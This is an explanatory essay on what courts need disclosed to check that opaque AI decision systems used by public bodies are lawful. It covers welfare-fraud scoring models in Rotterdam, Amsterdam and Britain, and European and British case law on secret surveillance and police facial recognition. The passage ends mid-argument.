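# What disclosure lets a court check that an opaque AI decision system is lawful

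## What has to be checked, and why is a learned system hard to check?

Public bodies use software to help them choose which benefit claims to examine or which tax returns to open. Some of these programs follow rules that an official wrote down. Others are learned systems, whose behaviour a developer fitted to past data through a process called training, without anyone writing out the rules. When a person challenges a decision that such a system influenced, the adjudicator (a court, tribunal or oversight body) needs information about the system to decide whether the operator (the public body or company that uses it) acted lawfully. But the operator may hold every file on a learned system and still be unable to explain why the system picked out one person.

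European human rights law supplies much of the framework for these checks. Guidance from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, sets out the tests developed for secret surveillance. An interference with private life must have a basis in domestic law that people can find and whose consequences they can reasonably foresee. It must also be necessary and proportionate, with safeguards against abuse. Judges have had few chances to apply these tests to AI. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the court's registry that does not bind the judges, describes both the regulations and the case law as being at an initial stage.

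### A benefits agency that scores its claimants

Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on the records of past investigations to find incorrect claims. The model gives every claimant a score between 0 and 1, and the agency refers the highest-scoring claimants to its investigators. One claimant scores 0.83. An investigator asks for her bank statements, visits her home and concludes that she has an undeclared partner. The agency cuts her payments, and she takes the agency to court.

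Rotterdam used a very similar system from 2017 to 2021. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, analyzes the city's model for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each welfare recipient, including age, language skills and caseworkers' remarks on physical appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and drew its investigations from the top tenth, about 1,000 people in an average year. Some only had to send in documents, while others had their homes visited by investigators who reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

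Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a milder version. Its official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), describes a model that scores requests for early payment of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. An employee reviews the riskiest requests and decides whether to pay. The department is also testing a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). However, it said in a written answer of October 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly to fraud investigation. Rotterdam is therefore the closer match to the imagined agency.

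### Six questions, and the evidence each one needs

The claimant's case can raise six separate questions. A judge with excellent evidence on one of them may still know nothing about the next.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is there a legal basis? | The statute or regulation that lets the agency score claimants and use this data to do it |
| Was the use foreseeable? | The published law and policy, as a claimant could have read them beforehand |
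| Is it proportionate? | Figures on fraud found, money saved and people troubled for nothing, and on what gentler methods would achieve |
| Does it discriminate? | Scores and investigation outcomes, broken down by group |
| Did the agency give adequate reasons? | What it told the claimant, set against what actually led to the decision |
| Was this decision correct? | The facts of her claim: income, savings, who lives in the house |

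A court can check legal basis and foreseeability largely by reading texts. For example, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, notes that the British department's privacy policy warns claimants that their data may be used to detect fraud and mentions artificial intelligence as a method. A court can start to assess whether that warning is clear enough without seeing any code.

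To judge whether the system is proportionate, a court needs figures that can't be found in the model itself. DWP reports that its model is about three times better at finding risky requests than a random control group, and that the legitimate claimants it flags wait a median of one extra day. But in a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP put the direct saving at less than £5.0m over three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests. It paid out 1.4 million advances in a single year. DWP argues that its controls as a whole prevented far more fraud indirectly, which may be right.

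A true statement about a model's inputs can leave open whether the model discriminates, as a British case shows. The fairness assessment found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff who reviewed the referred requests turned down both groups at an equivalent rate. The department retrained the model because of this mismatch. A year later, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined the same model. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says that the IMA was assured, through classified material, that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. Retraining may have changed the model in the meantime, but the two findings would be compatible even if it had not. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021)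 gives the usual explanation, which is that a seemingly neutral input, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy because it correlates with nationality or ethnicity. Ruling this out requires data on outcomes by group, not just a list of inputs. The department had usable data for only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the claimants it flagged had answered its equality questions.

The Rotterdam reporters had the code, the model file and the training data, and could show who got high scores. But the city withheld the labels showing which people had actually broken the rules, so Braun and colleagues could not test whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men.

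It can also be hard to give a claimant full reasons. The British employee who decides on an advance does not see a score or know whether a model sent her the request, because the department mixes in control cases to guard against bias. That precaution seems sensible, but it means she can tell a claimant why she refused the money and not why the request was singled out.

The court also has to check whether the agency was right about the claimant. In a random sample, about 21 percent of Rotterdam's recipients had broken a rule, and the city's own tests found its model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that means the model found 50 percent more rule-breakers, about 32 of every 100 people it flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not. A high score is therefore weak evidence about any one person, even when the model works as designed. And if the claimant does have an undeclared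 partner, the agency may still have selected her unlawfully.

### Training, weights and outputs

Training starts with a table of past cases. Each row is a person the agency once investigated, the columns hold what the agency knew about them, and a final column, the label, records "fraud" or "no fraud". The developer chooses a type of formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights.

A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, starts with random weights. The training program uses these weights to score a past case and compares the score, which is meaningless at first, with the label. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over all the cases, many times, until the errors stop shrinking, and the developer saves the weights to a file. When the agency later enters a new claimant's details, the program uses the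 saved weights to calculate a score, which is the output. An outsider may get to see only the outputs, or the weights as well.

The code is the least informative part. It contains the instructions for adjusting weights and for multiplying by them, and it need not mention missed appointments or undeclared partners. Much the same code, trained on hospital records, would predict which patients will be readmitted. The weights determine which claimants get high scores, and they get their values from the training data. In Rotterdam, age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, and even a careful reading of the code would not reveal this shortage.

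### Rules, a regression and a neural network

Suppose the agency had used an old-fashioned program with the line "refer any claim in which declared rent exceeds declared income". That line is the reason for the referral, so a judge can read it, ask whether the law allows it and check whether it applies to the claimant.

A small regression is a learned system too, but a readable one. It multiplies each fact by a weight, here called a coefficient, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With two made-up inputs it might look like this:

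z = −2.0 + 0.8 × (moved house this year) + 0.5 × (appointments missed)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A claimant who has moved and missed two appointments has z = −0.2 and a score of 0.45. Had she stayed put, z would be −1.0 and her score 0.27. Anyone can see that moving house counts for as much as 1.6 missed appointments, and can ask whether it should. (Why people who moved turned up more often among past fraud cases is another matter, on which the coefficients are no help.)

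A neural network chains many such sums together. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the result to every unit in the next layer. A network with Rotterdam's 315 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units has 315,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 weights, about 1.3 million, which is small by current standards. No single weight represents the effect of moving house. That fact feeds into all 1,000 units of the first layer and is combined there with every other fact, so it can raise one claimant's score and lower another's. An expert could print out every multiplication between the claimant's details and her score of 0.83, and check that each is right. The printout would be a complete account of the calculation, but a judge could not use it.

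Rotterdam's model was between the two. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person and each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. A single tree fits on a page, but the score combines the results of all 500. This kind of opacity is a matter of degree. It comes from size and interacting inputs, and requires no exotic mathematics.

Requiring readable models helps an agency give reasons for its decisions, but it may not reveal discrimination. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a case where discrimination showed up only in the outcomes. The city built a model of a deliberately explainable type, with 15 inputs, none of which referred explicitly to gender or racial background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch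 citizenship more often than citizens. Reweighting the training data largely closed this gap on test cases. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city shelved it that November.

Even checking the outcomes requires a court to decide which difference in error rates counts as discrimination, a legal question that engineers cannot settle for it. Amsterdam's first model flagged 43.88 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, against 25.86 percent of the Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.60 percent of the time) than about the non-Dutch (33.33 percent).

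### Secrecy, lack of expertise and opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three kinds of opacity that people often conflate. A company or a state may keep a system secret, the people who need to understand it may lack the technical training, or the mathematics of a large learned model may not match the way people reason and explain. The term is most useful when reserved for the third kind, where nobody, including the operator, can state the rule in terms a person can follow.

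Secrecy is a familiar reason a system is hard to check. DWP's transparency record lists its model's architecture, training data and even its name as "Withheld under FOI Act - S31", the exemption for law enforcement in Britain's freedom of information law. The department has all of this on file, so a judge who obtains the file, in open court or in private, can see what was withheld.

A court can receive the records it needs and still lack the expertise to interpret them. Rotterdam gave the reporters an ROC curve, a graph that plots a model's correct flags against its false alarms. Most readers would see a line slightly above a diagonal. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the graph for Braun and colleagues, read it as "essentially random guessing", a harsher assessment than the city's, which put the model at 50 percent better than chance. A court in this position needs an expert,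 and more documents would probably make things worse.

When a system is opaque, no document states its criteria and no expert already knows them. Rotterdam eventually handed over the source code, the list of inputs, its performance reports and the model file, and accidentally released the training data. The reporters still had to run experiments to find out how the model treated language or parenthood. The disclosure was valuable because it let them investigate, but the city had no statement of the model's criteria to give them.

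Sometimes an operator doesn't understand part of its system because it kept poor records, not because the system is opaque. One of Rotterdam's inputs stored the language a person spoke as a number. Many recipients had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and people with that code were over-represented in the high-risk group. Decent record-keeping would have prevented the confusion about the code. When an agency tells a court that its system is opaque, the problem may sometimes be its own records.

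Secrecy can also hide whether a model is opaque. The British record discloses only that its model is a "supervised binary classifier". That term covers both a regression with a dozen coefficients, which a judge could easily read, and a neural network with millions of weights. A claimant therefore cannot tell whether the model would be hard to understand if it were disclosed.

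## How do courts test the legality of secret surveillance?

Courts have spent decades testing surveillance systems that the state refuses to describe, because police and intelligence services hide their methods from the people they watch. In Europe, courts apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only "in accordance with the law", for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society.

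Much of the argument in surveillance cases is about the phrase "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights restated what it requires in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge to Britain's interception of internet traffic. The measure must have a basis in domestic law, so customary official practice alone is not enough. States usually meet this requirement by citing a statute that grants the power in broad terms.

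The law must also be accessible, meaning that the people it affects can find and read it. Britain's interception statute met this requirement, although several official reports had criticized its lack of clarity. Both Houses of Parliament had approved a code of practice that explained the statute, and the government had published the code online.

People must then be able to foresee how the law may affect them, and the law must contain safeguards against arbitrary use. In surveillance cases, the court examines these safeguards together with whether the surveillance is necessary, reasoning that a good law on secret powers should itself limit them to cases where they are needed.

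Someone who suspects that the state reads her email can rarely prove it, so the court lets people challenge a surveillance law without showing that the state used it against them. The judges therefore review the law largely in the abstract, by studying statutes, codes and oversight reports. A strong safeguard in one part of the system can make up for a weakness in another.

### Foreseeability without a warning

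In most areas of law, foreseeability allows people to adjust their behaviour, as when a driver keeps to a known speed limit. A suspect who knew when the police were likely to listen to his calls would stop using the phone. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided on the same day as the British case, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that foreseeability does not entitle people to know when they are likely to be wiretapped.

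People must be able to foresee the legal framework for secret surveillance. The law has to make clear in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may use a secret power. It also has to indicate how much discretion officials have and how they should exercise it. A reader of the British rules could learn, for example, that a warrant to fight serious crime lapsed after three months unless a minister renewed it, but not whether anyone was reading her messages.

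*Leander v. Sweden* (1987) concerned a man who lost a job at a naval museum after a secret security check. The court held that the law did not have to let him foresee precisely what checks the police would make. It added that judges may consider internal instructions and practices that are not formal law, if the people concerned know enough about their contents. But where the measures are secret, the law itself must indicate the scope of the officials' discretion.

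A person who doesn't know about a wiretap can't complain about it, so someone independent has to review the surveillance on their behalf. The review can happen when an official orders the surveillance, while it is running or after it has ended. The court considers a judge the best reviewer in principle, though it has accepted other bodies.

### From Malone to the six safeguards

The early cases concerned countries with very little law on secret surveillance. In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the police had tapped the phone of an antiques dealer they suspected of handling stolen goods. The Home Secretary had signed a warrant, as was customary, but the court ruled against Britain because it could not tell which parts of the custom were legal rules and which were at the government's discretion.

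In *Kruslin v. France* and *Huvig v. France* (1990), investigating judges had ordered phone taps, and the French courts had developed case law on how to carry them out. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this case law counted as law and that people could find it. It still ruled against France in both cases because French law did not define whose phones a judge could tap or for which offences, and did not require the judge to set a time limit.

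These gaps became a checklist. By *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the court had arrived at six minimum safeguards that statute law should set out:

1. the nature of the offences that may lead to an interception order
2. the categories of people whose phones the authorities may tap
3. a limit on how long the tapping may last
4. the procedure for examining, using and storing the data
5. the precautions for passing the data to others
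6. the circumstances in which the authorities may or must erase the recordings

Germany's law met the standard. Its intelligence service was searching international telecommunications for listed terms, and the court dismissed the complaint as manifestly ill-founded.

The European Court of Human Rights does not require statute to contain every detail of how a surveillance power will be used. Britain lost *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008) because its law had not shown clearly enough how officials would use a very wide power to intercept communications. By then the government had published a code of practice, which the court took as proof that a state can reveal some details of such a scheme without harming national security. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the court relied on that code and found no violation. It also accepted "national security" as a sufficiently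 clear ground for a warrant, because threats vary and are hard to define in advance. The court gave weight to the fact that anyone who suspected interception could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court for surveillance complaints, without first being officially notified of the interception.

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) confirmed that the six safeguards apply to national security cases as well as criminal ones. The court also considered who supervised the surveillance, whether anyone told the targets afterwards and what remedies they had. Russia's security services had equipment that gave them direct access to mobile phone networks, so they could listen without showing the phone company a warrant, and the court found a violation.

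It is unclear how much of this a court would apply to the imagined benefits agency. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), where investigators had followed a suspect by GPS, the court applied general principles on protection against arbitrariness rather than the six safeguards as such, because tracking someone's movements in public is less intrusive than listening to his calls. British judges have taken a similar approach to police facial recognition, and the less strict general principles may also be enough for scoring benefit records. But intelligence services get a relaxed standard of foreseeability because openness would defeat their work, and an agency that checks welfare claims can make that argument for only part of what it does.

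### Liberty v GCHQ and the rules below the waterline

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had to decide how much of the law a state can keep secret. The question arose after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked many documents in 2013. The documents drew attention to the American programmes Prism, which collects communications from internet companies, and Upstream, which collects them from traffic crossing the internet. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other campaign groups complained that British agencies, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, could receive this material without adequate published rules. They also challenged Britain's own bulk interception.

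The government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny secret surveillance operations. The tribunal therefore assumed that the alleged interception had happened and heard five days of public argument about whether it would be lawful. It then examined the agencies' internal rules, which the government's barrister described as arrangements "below the waterline", in a private hearing without the claimants.

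In *Liberty v The Government Communications Headquarters & Others* (2014), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that rules on sharing intelligence need not be in a statute or even a published code. It is enough that appropriate rules exist and are subject to proper oversight, that the public knows they exist, and that public material gives an adequate indication of their content.

The claimants argued that internal rules should not count as law, because the government could change them at an "executive whim" without going to Parliament. They also argued that the tribunal was not entitled to examine the secret rules. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It said unpublished rules could count, provided that the published ones indicated the scope of the discretion and how officials would use it. It had to read the secret rules to find out whether the safeguards were adequate and whether the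 public description of them was accurate. The second check seems essential, because a public description is of little use unless somebody can compare it with the rules themselves.

During the case the government agreed to publish a summary of some of the rules. According to the summary, the agencies could ask a foreign government for raw intercepts if a British warrant already covered the communications. Without a warrant, they could ask only if they were not deliberately evading British law, and the Secretary of State had to decide personally. The agencies had never made such a request. Also according to the summary, intercepts from abroad were subject to the same internal rules as those the agencies collected themselves. Once this information was public, the tribunal found the sharing arrangements lawful.

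That left the question of whether they had been lawful before. The government argued that a regime does not become unlawful just because it turns out that officials could have published more. It also said the public already knew a good deal, since a parliamentary committee had confirmed that warrants were in place. The claimants replied that nobody could have deduced the internal rules from the committee's statement, which left it unclear whether the warrants reflected a policy or had simply happened to exist. They objected that the government had published none of the rules' contents.

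In *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015), the tribunal agreed with the claimants and declared that the sharing regime had contravened the Convention before the disclosures, "but now complies". The agencies did not have to change their practices. The tribunal was satisfied that controls on arbitrary action existed and that only a public indication of what they were had been missing.

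According to Bernal, in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, called it extraordinary that two paragraphs from an internal policy, "little more than a promise", could satisfy the requirement of law. This is a fair description of what the public received, but the tribunal had also seen the arrangements that those paragraphs summarised.

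In June 2015 the tribunal compared the secret rules with what GCHQ had done. As the European Court of Human Rights later recounted, GCHQ had lawfully intercepted emails of Amnesty International but kept them for longer than its internal policies allowed. That court's first judgment in the *Big Brother Watch* case (2018) describes a similar lapse involving the Legal Resources Centre, a South African organisation. GCHQ had good grounds to select the centre's communications for examination, but staff had not followed the internal procedure for doing so. The tribunal found a breach of Article 8 in both instances. It could do so because the rules were written in terms that a judge could apply to the facts.

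### Bulk interception and search selectors

The tribunal had also held that Britain's own bulk interception was lawful and always had been. Claimants from the case took that question to the European Court of Human Rights, which joined their complaint to two others under the name *Big Brother Watch*. In 2021 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, disagreed with the tribunal.

Bulk interception starts with a cable and not a suspect. The intelligence service copies the traffic flowing through selected channels, called bearers, and searches it automatically. Analysts read some of what the search finds, and the service then keeps, uses or shares the results. The court reasoned that the intrusion grows at each of these stages. It also saw that the first two of the six safeguards, on offences and categories of people, don't fit a search for unknown threats. It therefore drew up eight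 matters that domestic law must define clearly:

1. the grounds on which the state may authorize bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which it may intercept an individual's communications
3. the procedure for granting authorization
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing the material to others
6. the limits on the duration of interception and on storage, and the circumstances in which the authorities must destroy the material
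7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and its powers to deal with failures
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with failures

The court also required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at every stage whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorize the operation at the outset, and the operation must be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

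However, the longer list is not necessarily stricter, because the court said it would assess the regime as a whole and accepted that wide grounds for interception could be lawful if other safeguards compensated for them. *Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary on the ruling, describes this as a shift away from minimum standards.

Selectors, the terms used to search the intercepted traffic, are the closest thing in the judgment to decision criteria. A "strong selector", such as an email address, is tied to a person, while a "complex query" combines several criteria. Selectors determine whose messages an analyst can open, much as the benefits agency's model determines whose claim an investigator will examine.

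In 2014 the British tribunal had found that including search words in a warrant was unnecessary and would be "entirely unrealistic". The British and Dutch governments made much the same argument to the Grand Chamber. GCHQ used many thousands of selectors and sometimes had to change them quickly. The Grand Chamber accepted that listing every selector might not be feasible, but held that the authorization must at least identify the types or categories of selectors. For strong selectors linked to identifiable people, the service must also justify each one as necessary and proportionate, record the justification, and have it verified by a separate internal check before anyone uses the selector.

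Britain already had part of this. An analyst who added a selector picked a reason from a drop-down menu and typed an explanation of why the search was necessary and proportionate. An independent commissioner could audit these records, and in 2016 was impressed by their quality. But nobody had to approve a strong selector before its use, and the minister who signed the warrant did not see even the categories of selectors. The minister was part of the government, so the authorization was not independent. The court treated these three faults as fundamental and found a violation, although it praised the commissioner and the tribunal.

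Swedish law had a system for approving categories of selectors in advance, but Sweden still lost its case, partly because people could not get an effective review afterwards.

These rulings do not require a state to publish any selector. The public can learn from the law that selectors exist and what rules apply to them. The authorizing body must know the categories of selectors, and the supervisor must be able to examine individual selectors and the reasons for them.

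The Strasbourg court was a little stricter than the British tribunal about disclosures made during a case. Britain disclosed during the case that it deleted most material much sooner than the two-year maximum in its published code. For data about communications, such as who contacted whom and when, the court said that foreseeability required the state to put these shorter periods into legislation or other general measures. But it found no violation in the arrangements for receiving foreign intercepts, which the tribunal had declared lawful after the disclosures made there. Britain had added those disclosed rules to its code by the time the court ruled.

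### The rulings of 2026

The European Court of Human Rights has since applied its surveillance case law by analogy to other secret measures, including a Bulgarian law that let the security services place undercover agents in private organisations (*Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, 2026). According to Vassileva's (2026) commentary on the case, the court unanimously found that Bulgarian law gave no effective guarantees against arbitrary action.

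*Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) explains in more detail what an independent check must involve. In 2021 a Bulgarian minister said that several authorities had been intercepting the communications of protesters, including politicians and activists, "nearly round the clock". Krasimir Kanev, who chaired a human rights association, asked the national security agency whether it had gathered intelligence on him or the association. The agency refused to say, and the Bulgarian courts upheld the refusal.

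The European Court of Human Rights did not object to the refusal as such, since a security agency may need to keep even the existence of a file secret. But it held that where a state removes transparency in this way, an independent body has to make up for it. That body must:

- be sufficiently independent
- ensure fair proceedings, with as much opportunity for each side to argue its case as possible
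- be capable of obtaining and scrutinising all relevant material
- be capable of properly considering whether the data processing complies with the Convention
- be capable of giving reasoned and legally binding decisions

A safeguard must also work in practice, and none did in Bulgaria. The Bulgarian courts had declined to order the agency to produce any material, even for their own inspection. The bureau that oversees surveillance wrote to the agencies, read their replies and told Kanev that it had found no sign of unlawful surveillance. But the bureau had no guaranteed access to all the files and could not order their destruction. The European Court of Human Rights noted that a data protection authority is an effective safeguard only if it can see the data directly. It found a violation of Article 8, by five votes to two according to The Sofia Globe's *European court*. The judgment was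 not yet final when the court delivered it.

None of these cases dealt with a learned system. *Article 8*, the European Court of Human Rights' list of selected rulings, has entries up to November 2026. Judging by the court's one-line summaries, none of the fifty most recent cases on the list dealt with a learned system either.

### The assumption that someone knows the rule

Under the surveillance cases, a state may hide its criteria from the public as long as an independent body can check them. This assumes that an official knows the criteria. For example, an analyst who enters an email address knows whose it is, or at least why it matters, and can record the reason. It also assumes that the independent body can understand what it reads and compare it with the law.

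Bulgaria's courts failed at the second step because they never examined the file. The familiar remedy is to give judges the file and the power to act on it. Secrecy was also the whole problem in *Liberty v GCHQ*, where the tribunal considered a few published paragraphs enough to solve it.

When a benefits agency uses a large neural network, no official knows the criteria the network applies. Staff could record a claimant's score of 0.83 but not why the network gave it, so they would have no reasons to point to. *Kanev* requires an independent body to obtain and scrutinise the material. That body could obtain the model file, but scrutinising it would be much harder.

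The tribunal could compare GCHQ's conduct with its written retention limit and see that they differed. It could run the same check on the agency's rules about who may see a score or how long to keep it, because people wrote those rules, but not on the model's choice of claimants.

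## Is it enough that the rules around the system are clear?

A court can examine the written rules for using a model even when it cannot read the model's criteria. British courts have done this with live facial recognition, in which police cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a list of wanted people. To decide whether the practice had a sufficient basis in law, the judges asked who the police may look for, where they may put the cameras, for what purpose and with whose approval. They did not require the police to show how the software recognises a face. If this approach works for learned systems in general, an operator could pass the legality test without disclosing anything about how its model works internally.

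### The South Wales watchlist

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near police cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in 2018. He sued, and the Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020) describes how the system worked. The software found each face in the video and turned its features into numbers, called a biometric template. It then scored the template's similarity to that of each person on a watchlist. If a score passed a threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether they showed the same person. If no score did, the system deleted the template almost at once, and no officer saw it. South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

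Face-matching software is normally a learned system, and most of the numbers in a template don't correspond to anything a witness could name. The court did not see this as a problem when it applied the legality test. It accepted that a police force's own policy can count as law if the force publishes it, and that more intrusive measures need more precise law. It considered facial recognition more intrusive than taking photographs but less intrusive than keeping people's fingerprints and DNA. Two reasons for ranking it above photography were that the processing was automatic and that the cameras scanned large numbers of people of no interest to the police.

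The force lost because of what its documents left out. One of them allowed the watchlist to include suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court found the first three categories objective, but the last could cover anyone who interested the police. The documents also contained no criteria for where the cameras could go. Individual officers therefore had too much discretion over both questions. (The force had also failed to comply with its equality duty, as Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, notes.)

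Disclosing the software would not have fixed either fault. An expert who understood every weight in it could not have told the court who belonged on the watchlist, because officers decided that.

### Mr Thompson and the London policy

Almost six years later, two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), upheld the policy of London's Metropolitan Police in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. In February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, walked past police cameras near London Bridge. The software wrongly matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. The officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and they threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch, a campaign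 group whose director, Silkie Carlo, was the other claimant.

The police replaced their policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement. The judges therefore never ruled on the stop itself, only on the new policy. It allows live facial recognition in three "use cases", each with its own rules:

| Use case | Who may be on the watchlist | Where the cameras may go |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots for crime or missing people | For crime: people suspected of the types of offence found in that hotspot, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and people under certain court orders. For missing people: everyone the force is looking for as missing | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres |
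| Security operations at critical infrastructure or threatened public events | Suspects in serious crimes or offences that threaten public safety, people wanted by the courts, people with terrorism convictions and some others | The site or event, the area within about 300 metres, or nearby transport access points |
| Specific intelligence about a person's whereabouts | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people and some victims of serious crime | The place where the person is likely to be |

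An officer who wants to use the cameras must apply in writing, and a senior officer must refuse if the operation would be disproportionate. The police normally announce each operation in advance and put up signs. Under the policy, an alert alone is not enough to justify arresting, searching or detaining anyone.

Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police could lawfully use the technology in some circumstances, but argued that the hotspot rules still let officers pick almost any busy place in London. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, refused to admit the expert evidence offered in support. They replied that a broad power can be lawful, and that the test is whether decisions depend on the law or on the will of the official who applies it. They adopted the definition of arbitrary decisions given by Lord Bingham, formerly Britain's senior law lord: those based on whim, caprice, malice or predilection,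 or made for an improper purpose.

The policy passed for three reasons. First, it tied many of the people on a watchlist to the place, since a theft suspect could be on the list for a hotspot where theft was common. Second, officers had to satisfy the rules on purpose, people and places together. Third, the required proportionality assessment included practical guidance, for example on clinics, places of worship and protests.

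The claimants did not argue that the use of the cameras was disproportionate or that the police had breached the equality duty. They pointed out that the police seemed to have used the same watchlist in different places. The judges agreed that lists of identical size, with 10,000 names or more, were unlikely to be a coincidence, but said this concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether it was clear enough. William Page, a legal academic writing for the law blog Inforrm, called the claimants' arguments "surprisingly narrow" and regretted that they had not pressed the point about race.

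Thompson has said he intends to appeal. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculative. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that two months later the police were planning to mount cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### A protester on the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights considered facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for holding a demonstration without giving notice. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, but the European Court accepted that they had used it, since nothing else explained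 how they had found him so quickly.

The European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that Russian law met the legality test. The law allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice, without limiting when, why or against whom they could do so. It also lacked procedures for authorization and supervision. These missing limits and procedures are rules about use, much like those missing in South Wales. But the court decided the case on proportionality, finding that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was unnecessary in a democratic society. A clearer Russian statute would probably not have changed that result, so an operator with good rules can still lose on this ground.

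### The argument in five steps

None of these rulings says in so many words that a model's inner workings are irrelevant to legality. The two British cases do suggest an argument for that conclusion:

1. The legality test protects people from arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions that depend on an official's will and not on law.
2. The choices that could be arbitrary are whom to look for, where, why and whether to go ahead. People make all of these choices.
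3. Published rules can limit these choices without describing the software.
4. The software makes no such choice. It measures how similar two faces are, and an officer checks the result.
5. The operator can therefore pass the legality test without disclosing how the model works.

The first step is somewhat narrow, because foreseeability also concerns what the public can learn from the law. But the argument depends most on the fourth step, which is close to true for a tool that only matches faces.

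Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* compares facial recognition to posting scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event. The comparison works because the software doesn't create the suspicion. A person is on the watchlist because a court issued a warrant or the police had grounds to suspect them, and a judge can examine either without knowing anything about biometric templates. The officer who receives an alert can also check it by looking at the two pictures, since nearly everyone can compare faces.

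Mistakes are also easy to count without inspecting the model's weights. From January to early September 2024, the London system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 percent of its alerts were false. In the rest of that year it produced 453 alerts, none of them false, and from January to 10 October 2025 it produced 12 false alerts.

Even so, the judges needed slightly more than the rules. Some people on a London watchlist have no connection with the place where the cameras are. The judges accepted this because, they reasoned, extra names make the scanning no more intrusive for innocent passers-by. Their own judgment, however, includes figures that suggest otherwise. In tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the software wrongly matched about 1 in 60,000 people when the watchlist had 1,000 names, and about 1 in 6,000 when it had 10,000. London's lists averaged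 about 15,500 names in the months after the new policy began, while those in South Wales had 400 to 800. The police have since reduced the risk by raising the threshold for an alert from 0.6 to 0.64, and the false match rate on the street is much lower than in the tests. But reading the policy would not reveal that the software makes more false matches with longer watchlists.

Discrimination raises the same difficulty. Holgate and Farbey accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legality test itself. A police witness told them that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Nobody disputed this or referred the judges to the text of the laboratory's report. If the claimants had contested the point, the court would have needed the test results, and perhaps the tests themselves.

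For face matching, clear rules give a court most of the information it needs to check that the system is lawful, and error rates and settings can supply the rest. The court would rarely need to look inside the model.

### When the score is the ground for suspicion

Suppose the imagined benefits agency copies the London approach. It publishes a policy that allows it to score only current claimants, and only to find incorrect claims. A senior official must approve each round of scoring, and nobody may cut a payment because of a score alone. These are sensible rules, and a judge could check whether the agency follows them.

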